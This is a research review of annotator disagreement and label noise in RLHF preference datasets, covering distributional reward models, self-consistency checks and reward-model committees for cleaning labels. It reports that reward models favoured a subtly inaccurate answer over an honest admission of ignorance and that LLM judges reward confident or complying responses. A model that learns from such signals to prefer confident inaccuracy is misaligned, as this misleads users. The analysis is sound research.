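The researchers inferred the causes from the text, without asking the annotators, and categorized only contested pairs. Applying the same categories to pairs on which annotators agreed would show whether differences in length or format are more common in contested pairs. Annotators' expertise may also matter, since *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that MultiPref's crowd workers and experts often disagreed about individual items.

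### Reward models treat contested pairs like agreed ones

A reward model could represent disagreement by giving the two responses similar scores. To test whether reward models do this, Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models based on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, some on the majority label for each pair and others on all the individual annotators' labels. They measured the average probability that each model assigned to the response it preferred in new pairs, a probability that is 50% when the two scores are equal.

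| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed preference | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Agreed tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Contested | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Contested, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

On MultiPref, the models were about as confident on contested pairs as on agreed ones. On HelpSteer2, they were 3 to 4 points less confident on contested pairs, but still much closer to their confidence on agreed pairs than to 50%. Training on all the labels lowered the models' confidence on agreed pairs almost as much as on contested ones. The last row covers only about 70 pairs per dataset, so its slightly higher figures may be due to chance.

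The likely problem is that a reward model must predict from the text alone which new pairs people will disagree about. Large differences in length or format between two responses give annotators more to disagree about, but they also give the reward model more to score.

Language models acting as judges had a similar problem. On MultiPref, a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt picked a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones. When annotators disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the response that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%. In a separate test with ambiguous prompts, responses that covered several interpretations scored 8.48 out of 10 on average, while those that asked for clarification scored 6.94. A developer who optimizes for such a judge would therefore have little reason to train a model to ask for clarification.

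### Predicting a distribution of judgments

Zhang and colleagues' alternative predicts two numbers for each response, an average score μ and a spread σ, which reflects how much annotators differ about it. It treats the difference between two scores as a normal distribution:

r(A) − r(B) ~ N(μ_A − μ_B, σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to score similar responses alike. During training, it is proportional to the share of annotators who called the pair a tie. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything larger as a significant preference for A. The same cut-offs apply to B on the negative side. The area under the curve in each range gives a predicted share of annotators, and training brings these shares closer to the actual ones.

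To identify contested pairs, the researchers calculated |μ_A − μ_B| − λ(σ_A + σ_B), choosing λ on separate data. A low value means the averages are close, the spreads are wide, or both. They evaluated this measure by its AUROC (0.5 for guessing), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more contested than a randomly chosen agreed one.

| Reward model | MultiPref, AUROC | MultiPref, accuracy | HelpSteer2, AUROC | HelpSteer2, accuracy |
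|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 0.458 | 66.3% | 0.482 | 68.3% |
| Average and spread | 0.615 | 66.4% | 0.582 | 68.4% |
| Probability of each of the five scores | – | – | 0.648 | 65.9% |

The gain on MultiPref was about 0.16, with no loss of accuracy in predicting annotators' choices. But an AUROC of 0.615 is too low to tell reliably whether any single pair is contested, so the model is more useful for finding groups of items to inspect. Zhang and colleagues used the five-score model to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. Of the 50 most divisive prompts, 21 involved disagreement about whether to comply or refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time.

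A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent annotators split into two camps. Wang, He and colleagues instead generated 32 possible scores for each response with a diffusion model, which can produce distributions of any shape. The scores fell into separate groups for 55.5% of HelpSteer2 responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at least 2 points, but also for 37.6% of those whose ratings differed by at most 1 point. The model therefore often predicted camps where annotators nearly agreed. The annotators' ratings are also limited evidence of camps, because each response has only three to five ratings and one careless score can look like a separate group.

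### What a 60/40 split passes on to training

Suppose ten careful annotators judge a pair, and six prefer A while four prefer B.

| Method | What the reward model learns from | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A wins | A 60/40 split from a unanimous choice |
| Averaging | A wins 60% of the time, a score gap of 0.41 | Weak preferences from strong ones |
| Average and spread | The shares of ties, slight preferences and significant preferences | Two separate camps from one wide range of opinion |

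Averaging the votes keeps the gap between two responses' scores small, whereas taking the majority vote lets training widen it as far as the other pairs allow. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that Bradley–Terry models learn smaller gaps from vote shares than from majority labels.

A distributional model can also record how strongly people feel, but only if the data contains that information. The 60% share determines only the ratio of the average difference to its spread, about 0.25. The average could be 0.25 with a spread of 1, or 1 with a spread of 4. With the cut-offs above, about 15% of annotators would have a significant preference in the first case and 72% in the second. Fang and colleagues prove that choices between two responses can't distinguish such cases, because multiplying every average and spread by the same number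 leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Zhang and colleagues could distinguish them because their annotators had indicated how strong their preferences were.

For datasets without this information, Fang and colleagues add two labels to each response, showing whether it exceeds a low and a high standard of quality. A model trained on MultiPref with labels from another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the same design without the labels. On a second benchmark it scored 58.2%, slightly below an ordinary Bradley–Terry model's 59.3%. The labels added new information about quality, so the gain on RewardBench may not come entirely from measuring disagreement better.

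Even when the reward model learns the split accurately, training the language model can erase it, just as it amplifies a mild preference for length. If the model starts out writing A and B equally often and the drift penalty β is 0.05, the ideal solution favours A by about 3,300 to 1. To keep the model's answers at 60/40, β would have to be 1. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses this sharpening as "preference collapse".

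Predicting a spread doesn't prevent collapse if the developer trains only on the average. The developer could instead leave out contested pairs or subtract a penalty for spread, which favours responses that few people dislike. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) propose training several reward models so that the share scoring each response higher matches the annotators' split. If annotators split 60/40 between A and B, three of five reward models would score A higher and two would score B higher. The developer would then use each reward model to train a separate language model. This doesn't require annotator identities, but someone still has to decide which language model answers which user.

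### The dispute over filtering

The case for filtering out minority labels is that many of them are wrong, and a reward model should not learn from them. Some disagreement does disappear when annotators can check facts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project on preference data, reports that people working with language models matched a trusted set of labels more often than people working without them, particularly on objective tasks. On the measure with the larger difference, agreement with the trusted labels rose from 81% to 87%.

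RE-PO improved win rates on MultiPref by giving some annotators' labels less weight, even though Cao and colleagues describe the disagreement in that dataset as genuine. This result also seems to support weighting labels down, but it can't show whether the trained model still serves the people whose labels lost influence, because a language model decided the win rates and such judges tend to pick a side on contested pairs.

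Opponents of filtering argue that it discards legitimate views. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) distinguishes annotation errors, where someone chose a label for an invalid reason, from human label variation, which reflects real ambiguity or subjectivity. Better training and clearer guidelines can reduce errors, but the paper argues that developers should not try to eliminate variation. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) likewise recommends training on the full distribution of labels. If a developer keeps only the majority's label on the database-server prompt, the model learns that one reading of an ambiguous request is correct.

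Hate-speech labels provide some evidence that disagreement isn't just misreading. In HateXplain, a dataset of social media posts, annotators highlighted the words that led to their label. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) looked at posts near the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive". In 58.2% of cases where two annotators chose different labels, more than half of the words highlighted by either were highlighted by both. These pairs had noticed much of the same evidence but placed the boundary differently, though some annotators may have misunderstood where the guidelines placed it.

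One reply to the opponents is that some preferences are mistaken or unacceptable, even when people hold them sincerely. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, accepts the criticism of training on a single aggregate preference but still calls for a fixed minimum standard. It acknowledges that this standard would rule out a vast array of actual human preferences. Someone would have to set the standard, and annotators' votes can't determine what it should be.

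Another reply is that a single model must still give an answer. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a result by Shirali and colleagues that, under certain conditions, the best single model maximizes the average reward across user types. Calculating that average may require knowing which annotator gave each label, which many datasets don't include.

The strength of this reply depends on the cause of the disagreement. A model can ask what the user meant by an ambiguous prompt, and it can adjust length and format to the user's wishes. But when annotators disagree about whether it should refuse a request, it can't do both, so the developer has to choose a policy. If the developer drops the dissenting labels instead, whichever annotators happened to be in the majority set the policy.

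### Telling errors from lasting differences

The most direct way to separate errors from legitimate variation is to ask annotators for their reasons. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from another in 500 items. They wrote a one-sentence explanation for every label they chose, 1,933 in total, and then judged which explanations were valid. This method doubles the work, and people can write a plausible reason for a careless choice.

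More recent methods use other evidence. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors and models the remaining disagreement as a distribution. But it counts disagreement as legitimate only if it doesn't change which of the two responses ranks higher, which excludes the disputes Zhang and colleagues studied. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse tracking to record how annotators read. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and longer or looping reading paths with disagreement. These associations may help identify hesitant annotators, but an annotator can also loop back through two responses because the choice is hard.

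Repeating questions can separate random errors from lasting differences without asking for reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using inconsistent answers to the same question as a sign that an annotator has no real preference, and excluding or down-weighting such answers. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous choices between two responses, with one answer per person, can't show whether disagreement is random or lasting. If some annotators answer twice, and their two answers are independent apart from their underlying preferences, then

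(disagreement between different annotators) − (disagreement of annotators with themselves) = τ/2

Here τ measures lasting disagreement as the variance between annotators' average answers, where choosing A counts as 1 and choosing B counts as −1.

Two different annotators disagree 48% of the time on the 60/40 pair. Subtracting the rate at which annotators contradict themselves when they judge the pair again gives the portion due to lasting differences between people. If everyone has a settled preference, annotators never contradict themselves, and lasting differences account for all 48 points. If everyone chooses A at random 60% of the time, annotators contradict themselves 48% of the time, and lasting differences account for none of the disagreement. If they contradict themselves 20% of the time, lasting differences account for 28 points. Annotators who remember their first answer will seem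 more settled than they are.

Some annotators may have no preference. A 50/50 split could mean that everyone is indifferent and picked a side only because the form required it. Saravanan and colleagues show that letting people abstain or declare a tie reveals this indifference, which repeating the question does not. Using both methods, a developer can decide whether to average out the noise, adapt responses to different users, or ask the user for more detail.

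The method needs far more labels than most datasets have. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues used 512 single answers per pair, plus up to 64 repeated pairs of answers and 64 answers with the option to abstain. They haven't tested it on real annotators. With three to five annotators per pair, a developer could at best estimate lasting disagreement for groups of similar pairs, such as pairs whose responses differ mainly in length.

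Lasting disagreement can also come from mistakes. An annotator who wrongly believes that the sieve of Eratosthenes finds group generators will choose the response that says so every time, just as an annotator who prefers short answers will keep choosing them. Repeated choices alone can't show whether the cause is a mistake or a preference, though a gold question would expose the mathematical mistake.

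## PRISM and PluriHarms: whether annotators agree with themselves

Annotators can agree closely with one another even when each person's answers are unstable. Suppose 90% of annotators call a request harmful under one wording, and 90% call it harmless under another. Two annotators who see the same wording agree 82% of the time, which is high for preference data. Yet at least 80% of them would contradict themselves if they saw both wordings. A developer can detect this inconsistency only by asking the same person more than once.

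*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, an ICML 2026 position paper by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, applies this idea to two public datasets. The paper draws on decades of survey research. In 1964 Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. A constructed preference is one that a person forms during the task, from whatever stands out at that moment. For example, people make different choices about a treatment when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% mortality rate, though the facts are identical.

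### Four checks on one person's answers

In a test–retest check, an annotator sees the same item again later. A framing check rewords the item without changing its meaning, and an order check swaps the positions of the two responses. The table gives the share of pairs on which each imaginary annotator would choose the same response both times.

| How the annotator chooses | Same pair again | Order swapped | Prompt reworded |
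|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the first response | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Reacts to striking words in the prompt | 100% | 100% | Lower |
| Always picks the longer response | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Has a settled preference | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last two rows are identical, so these checks can't distinguish a settled preference from a settled bias.

A cross-item check compares an annotator's answers to different items that involve the same value, such as privacy. Its results are harder to interpret because an annotator may have good reasons for treating two privacy questions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that no consistency check can detect differences in interpretation. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can still answer consistently. The researchers suggest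 interviewing annotators to find such differences.

### Repeated items in PRISM

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links the ratings of 1,500 people to individual IDs, so researchers can compare ratings by the same person. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They report that 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent.

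Many of these pairs were not true repeats. *PRISM-X* (2026), which uses the same data, reports that participants wrote an opening prompt and rated responses from up to four models. At each later turn, they rated two more responses from the model they had liked best. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and different responses to the same prompt can deserve very different scores.

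An appendix gives a much higher inconsistency rate, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs, at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't explain the difference. If the larger set matches items by prompt alone, most of its pairs would be different responses to the same prompt, and the high rate might only mean that people could tell good responses from bad ones. The paper also reports that the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs, which is much closer to the rate in the larger set than in the smaller one.

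The strictest comparison required the same prompt, response and model, which left 44 pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Pairs | Example | Ratings by one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral answer on whether Kanye is a good role model | 87, 54 |
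| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A response that just repeats the prompt | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled | 1 (2%) | A model agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 |

The 57% is a share of pairs that the researchers selected for inconsistency. They acknowledge that this design can't show how common non-attitudes are, because it leaves out every identical item that someone rated about the same twice. The sample is also smaller than 44 pairs suggests. One person's three ratings of the greeting differ from one another by 40, 50 and 90 points, so they can supply three of the pairs.

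All 25 non-attitudes came from factual questions or generic exchanges, such as greetings and thanks. None came from matters of opinion or values, where the paper argues the problem matters most. The researchers present this pattern as support for their categories, but this reasoning is partly circular because they judged that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, and so counted a large gap on a greeting as a non-attitude.

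Some of these paired ratings may have been made on the same occasion, although the paper assumes they were made on separate ones. In one pair, a user thanks the model for its advice and the model replies that it was happy to give tips on investing. The model probably produced that reply twice in one turn and the annotator had to rate both copies, since the same person is unlikely to have written that message and received that reply in two different conversations. The gap between the ratings would then reflect arbitrary use of the rating slider and would be weak evidence about stability over time.

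### Reworded prompts in PluriHarms

For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate 150 prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful a helpful answer would be. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among them and compared each person's ratings within each pair. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of the 673 comparisons (35.7%).

Similar prompts in this dataset can differ in harm by design. Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each original prompt, from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other in four of the seven pairs. For example, one prompt asks how a school records grades, and the other asks what personal details it keeps on its students. In 106 comparisons, the annotator rated the more harmful prompt more than 15 points higher. Ghafouri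 and colleagues count these as consistent in their follow-up analysis, but these comparisons make up 44% of the 240 inconsistencies in the headline figure.

The other three pairs are a better test, because the researchers considered the prompts equivalent. On these, 16.7% of comparisons differed by more than 30 points.

| Topic of the two prompts | Average ratings | Annotators whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
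|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

One annotator gave the two reactor prompts 100 and 0. But the group's averages also differ by 15 points, so annotators tended to agree on which prompt was worse. They may have reacted to that prompt's wording, which mentions ignoring alarms, or they may have seen a real difference that the researchers missed. In either case, adding annotators would not close the gap.

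The average ratings for the app are almost equal, although more than a fifth of annotators changed their rating sharply. These changes cancel out across 90 people, but would not in a dataset with one annotator per item.

### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's harm verdict for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. Annotators with above-median inconsistency rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm ratings was −0.65. They conclude that inconsistent annotators tend to be more lenient, so their inconsistency is not just random noise.

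This analysis measures inconsistency in a different way, without repeated or reworded prompts. It sorts the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculates for each annotator:

inconsistency ratio = (variance of ratings within a theme) / (variance expected in a random set of that annotator's ratings)

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as they would across unrelated prompts. But prompts on one theme range from mild to dangerous, so a careful annotator's ratings should vary.

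Suppose two annotators each apply a fixed standard consistently. The strict one gives 100 to 80% of all prompts and 0 to the rest, while the lenient one gives 100 to only 20% and 0 to the rest. On a theme with ten fairly harmful prompts, the strict annotator gives all ten 100, and the lenient one gives 100 to the worst five and 0 to the others. The strict annotator's ratio is then 0 and the lenient one's is about 1.7. People who rate nearly everything at the top of the scale therefore tend to look consistent, which could explain at least part of the link between inconsistency and leniency.

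The 18.6% figure appears to add together two separate results. PluriHarms repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and took the majority verdict, counting ratings above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when the annotators came only from the more consistent half, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half, for a total of 28 prompts, or 18.7%. Because PluriHarms favors borderline prompts, drawing from a random half would probably change some verdicts too, but the paper reports no such comparison.

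If the ratio partly measures leniency, filtering by it would make the labels stricter, and a developer could mistake this change in whose values count for an improvement in quality.

Demographic and psychological traits, including age, education, politics and religion, did not usefully predict the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance. The ratio varied much more between themes (variance 0.036) than between annotators (0.008), as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of prompts than others.

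### The objections about inattention and cost

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that annotators weren't paying attention, because the inconsistent ratings persist among people who passed attention checks and rated clear-cut items sensibly. Li and colleagues had removed 8 of 108 participants for failing any of three checks. The remaining 100 gave clearly harmful prompts an average rating of 92.0 and clearly benign ones 6.6.

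Three checks can easily miss occasional lapses of attention, since someone who stops reading on 10% of items would still pass all three at least 73% of the time. The equivalent pairs are better evidence for the researchers' reply. Lapses alone probably can't explain why large differences were more than four times as common for the app and reactor pairs as for the Goldman Sachs pair, because lapses should affect all three pairs about equally.

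Ghafouri and colleagues argue that a small number of repeats is enough to be useful, in response to the further objection that repeating items costs too much. In their example, five annotators each rate 2,000 items at 50 cents a rating, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend giving each person at least 15 to 20 repeated items and leaving at least 20 items between repeats, so that annotators don't just remember their first answer.

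Few annotators in public datasets rate 2,000 items. Twenty repeats would add about 11% to the work of MultiPref's average annotator and 30% to that of Community Alignment's median annotator. They would also give only a rough score for each person, with a margin of error of about 18 points for someone who gives the same answer 80% of the time. The rate for a whole dataset is easier to measure, since 500 repeats spread over many annotators would give it to within about 4 points.

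### Other measurements of self-consistency

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test–retest in which ten participants compared pairs of responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 59% (17 of 29) when they had first called one response only slightly better, and 74% otherwise. The researchers then tested their models only on the pairs with strong preferences. With so few participants the figures are imprecise, but they suggest that close calls account for much of the instability.

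A larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), used moral choices instead of chatbot responses. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions, and six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. Participants departed from their usual choice about 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and did so more often when it involved more trade-offs. At a 20% departure rate, two answers from the same person to the same comparison match about 68% of the time, the same as in the three-day retest.

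Keswani and colleagues argue that developers should not treat every changed answer as an error. Some participants appeared to answer at random, but others came to rely on fewer factors over time, and a person may also change an answer after thinking harder. In the interviews in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), for example, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should matter when the interviewer asked for their reasons. A developer who excluded everyone who changed an answer would remove such people along with those who had guessed. Comparing answers within and between sessions could help tell the two apart, since guessing produces contradictions in both, while a lasting change of mind mostly shows up between sessions.

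People can also lose track of what they chose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 annotators choose between two responses and then justify each choice on a new page. Four times per person, the page secretly showed the rejected response as the chosen one. Annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One person chose an answer linking the name Lucifer to the planet Venus, but after the swap praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate".

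The 91% shows that people can write a convincing justification for a choice they didn't make, which is another reason not to treat written justifications like Community Alignment's as proof of a preference. The figure is not a rate of wrong labels, because the swap came after the choice and annotators couldn't see the two responses side by side.

### From unstable answers to rewards

Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve one. Keswani and colleagues found that simple models had error rates 5–16% higher when predicting the choices of the least stable participants. But part of that increase is unavoidable, because no model can predict an answer the person gives at random.

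Wu simulated the effect by training reward models on a public preference dataset and reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 10% lowered the models' accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of the better and worse responses fell faster, halving at about 16% reversed labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. A developer who monitored only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. Reversing half the labels, which leaves no information about quality, also raised the correlation between score and response length from 0.16 to 0.39. Unstable labels may add to a length bias even if no annotator prefers longer responses.

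The effect also depends on which labels are wrong. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps removed nearly all of the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. This is a concern because annotators seem to contradict themselves most often on close calls. But Wu reversed every label in the affected group. An annotator with no preference would choose the worse response only about half the time, which adds noise but doesn't systematically favor that response.

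## Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data: finding wrong labels with models

A developer has to plan repeated questions before annotators start work. Many finished public datasets have only one label per pair, so researchers can't use them to check whether annotators agree with one another or with themselves. To find wrong labels in these datasets, they often use a model as a second opinion. Many have tested their methods on a dataset that Anthropic described in 2022.

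### How Anthropic collected the labels

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowd workers chatted with Anthropic's language models. At every turn, the worker saw two responses and chose one to continue with. In the helpfulness conversations, workers asked for help with a task and chose the more helpful and honest response. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful response, so the reward model was trained on the reverse of their choices. The project produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

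Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and it did not screen them by the quality of their labels. Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers assessed them by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, assuming good writers would also be good judges. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as valuable as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. But only the worker holding a conversation judged each pair of responses in it, so workers' errors could average out only across similar pairs, during reward-model training.

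When the researchers later judged about 320 of the pairs, they agreed with the crowd workers about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with that in OpenAI's projects. In the Reddit project, Stiennon and colleagues measured 77% agreement between labelers and researchers on one subset, and the InstructGPT labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The 63% figure has a margin of error of about 5 points. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on it than on the full test set.

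The 63% agreement between researchers and crowd workers corresponds to a kappa of 0.26, since 50% agreement is expected by chance. If the two groups made independent errors at the same rate, each would have been right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were always right, 37% of the labels in the sample would have been wrong.

Anthropic's largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowd workers did, even though it had learned from the crowd workers' labels. Random errors partly cancel out during training, so a reward model can be more accurate than its labels. Cleaning data with a model depends on this effect, but errors that annotators share don't cancel out. The crowd workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. On a test that Anthropic's researchers wrote, the reward model strongly preferred a subtly inaccurate account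 of US presidential elections to an honest admission of ignorance. If a developer used this reward model to check labels, it could flag correct labels as errors on such pairs.

The dataset was large, public and noisy, which made it well suited to testing cleaning methods. By 2024, researchers were calling it the most popular open dataset of human feedback for alignment research.

### A vote of ten reward models

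Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on Anthropic's labels, shuffling the order of the data each time. For pair i and reward model m, let d_im be the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The researchers then calculated the mean and spread of these gaps:

μ_i = (1/10) × Σ_m d_im

σ_i = √[(1/10) × Σ_m (d_im − μ_i)²]

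A negative mean shows that the reward models, taken together, prefer the response that the annotator rejected. The paper gives three examples:

| Prompt | Chosen response | Rejected response | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.00 | 0.22 |
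| A singer's home address | Refuses | Gives an address | 9.16 | 0.99 |

The mean was negative for about 25% of the training pairs, even though the reward models had trained on those labels. This share probably depends on how long training lasts, because a large model can eventually memorize most of its training labels. The spread was less useful for finding errors. It was highest at both ends of the ranking, so the reward models' estimates of the gap varied most on pairs where the mean was furthest from zero.

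To measure what each part of the data contributed, the researchers ranked the pairs by mean and trained a new reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on a validation set of other pairs from the same dataset. Those trained on the next two tenths were about 50% accurate, and the rest did clearly better. The top tenth did not produce the best model. Its pairs were so easy that the training loss quickly fell toward zero while the validation loss rose, which suggests that the model was learning superficial patterns.

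Wang and colleagues tried several treatments:

- **Flipping** swaps the chosen and rejected responses in the lowest 10% of pairs.
- **Softening**, or label smoothing, replaces the usual loss with −(1 − α) log p − α log(1 − p), where p is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. With α at 0.1, the loss is lowest when p is 90%, so training stops widening the score gap at about 2.2.
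- **An adaptive margin** uses the mean from the ten reward models to set how large a gap training should aim for. In its usual form, the loss is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − μ). (The paper prints μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training, presumably by mistake.)

The margin also reduces the weight of suspect labels. If the new reward model currently scores both responses equally, a label with a mean of −2 has a weight of 0.12 and a label with a mean of 2 has a weight of 0.88, instead of the usual 0.50.

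The researchers then trained language models with the resulting reward models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those from ordinary training:

| Treatment | Harmlessness: win / tie / lose | Helpfulness: win / tie / lose |
|---|---|---|
| Margin only | 22% / 72% / 6% | 21% / 58% / 21% |
| Flipping only | 66% / 24% / 10% | 20% / 60% / 20% |
| Flipping and margin | 59% / 35% / 6% | 28% / 56% / 16% |
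| Softening and margin | 69% / 24% / 7% | 24% / 60% / 16% |

The improvement was large for harmlessness but small for helpfulness, where flipping labels alone won as often as it lost. Cleaner labels might help less in normal training, because the researchers left out the usual penalty for drift, and that penalty limits the damage from a reward model's mistakes.

### When the checker has learned the same bias

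The low accuracy after training on the bottom 20% of the data does not prove that those labels were wrong. The ten reward models had identified labels that contradict the general pattern, which most validation labels follow. A reward model trained only on these exceptions would have low validation accuracy even if they were correct.

Wang and colleagues also report that flipping these labels improved accuracy, which they take as confirmation that the labels were noisy. But reversing every label in a group just reverses the sign of the reward a model learns from it. If the original labels lead to 40% accuracy, the flipped ones should lead to about 60%, whatever the reason for the low accuracy.

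GPT-4's labels are better evidence because they did not come from the ten reward models. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 validation pairs with the highest means. The rate was 54.4% for pairs with means near zero and 16.4% for the 500 with the lowest means, so many of the labels in that last group are probably wrong. Still, language models used as judges tend to favor long answers, so GPT-4 and the reward models may share some errors.

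Flipping labels based on a vote of models trained on the same data can make a shared bias worse. Suppose the shorter response is better in a group of similar pairs, but 60% of annotators choose the longer one. The reward models learn to prefer the longer response, so their vote marks the correct 40% of labels as wrong. Flipping those labels would raise the error rate from 60% to 100%. If only 20% of annotators had chosen wrongly, the same procedure would have reduced the error rate from 20% to zero.

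Flipping labels also hides legitimate disagreement, as discarding outlying ratings did in HelpSteer2. Flipping only the lowest 10% of pairs limits this problem. If careful annotators split 70 to 30 on a kind of pair, a well-calibrated reward model would give the minority's labels a mean of about −0.85, far above the −5.86 in the study-advice example.

### A committee trained on other data

To reduce the circularity, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, used eight existing reward models that scored highly on RewardBench. They counted how many of the eight agreed with each of Anthropic's labels:

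| Reward models that agree with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

If eight reward models each made independent errors on a quarter of pairs, all eight would be wrong about a correctly labelled pair only once in about 65,000 cases. So when all eight disagree with a label, either the label is wrong or the models share a bias. A shared bias is plausible because developers often train reward models on overlapping data labelled by language models.

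Yeh and colleagues had three annotators judge 40 pairs from each row of the table. The annotators could also answer that both responses were good or both were bad, and had to explain their choices. From these explanations, the researchers identified six sources of unreliable feedback. The table shows how common each was in three kinds of problem cases:

| Source | All eight reward models and the new annotators oppose the label | New annotators call both responses bad | New annotators disagree |
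|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator's mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Highly subjective question | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both responses | 9% | 36% | 4% |

One label was clearly a mistake. A user who already liked board games asked for other date ideas, and the chosen response suggested board games again, while the rejected one offered dancing, hiking and cooking. Annotators' criteria can also differ as a matter of preference. For example, some want a direct answer, while others want the model to ask a question first.

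The cleaning method flips a label when all eight reward models disagree with it, on the assumption that the annotator made a mistake. It deletes harmlessness pairs when only one to three reward models agree with the label, because both responses are often bad. It keeps everything else, including most of the subjective cases. The published percentages imply that it flips about 7% of the dataset and deletes another 8%.

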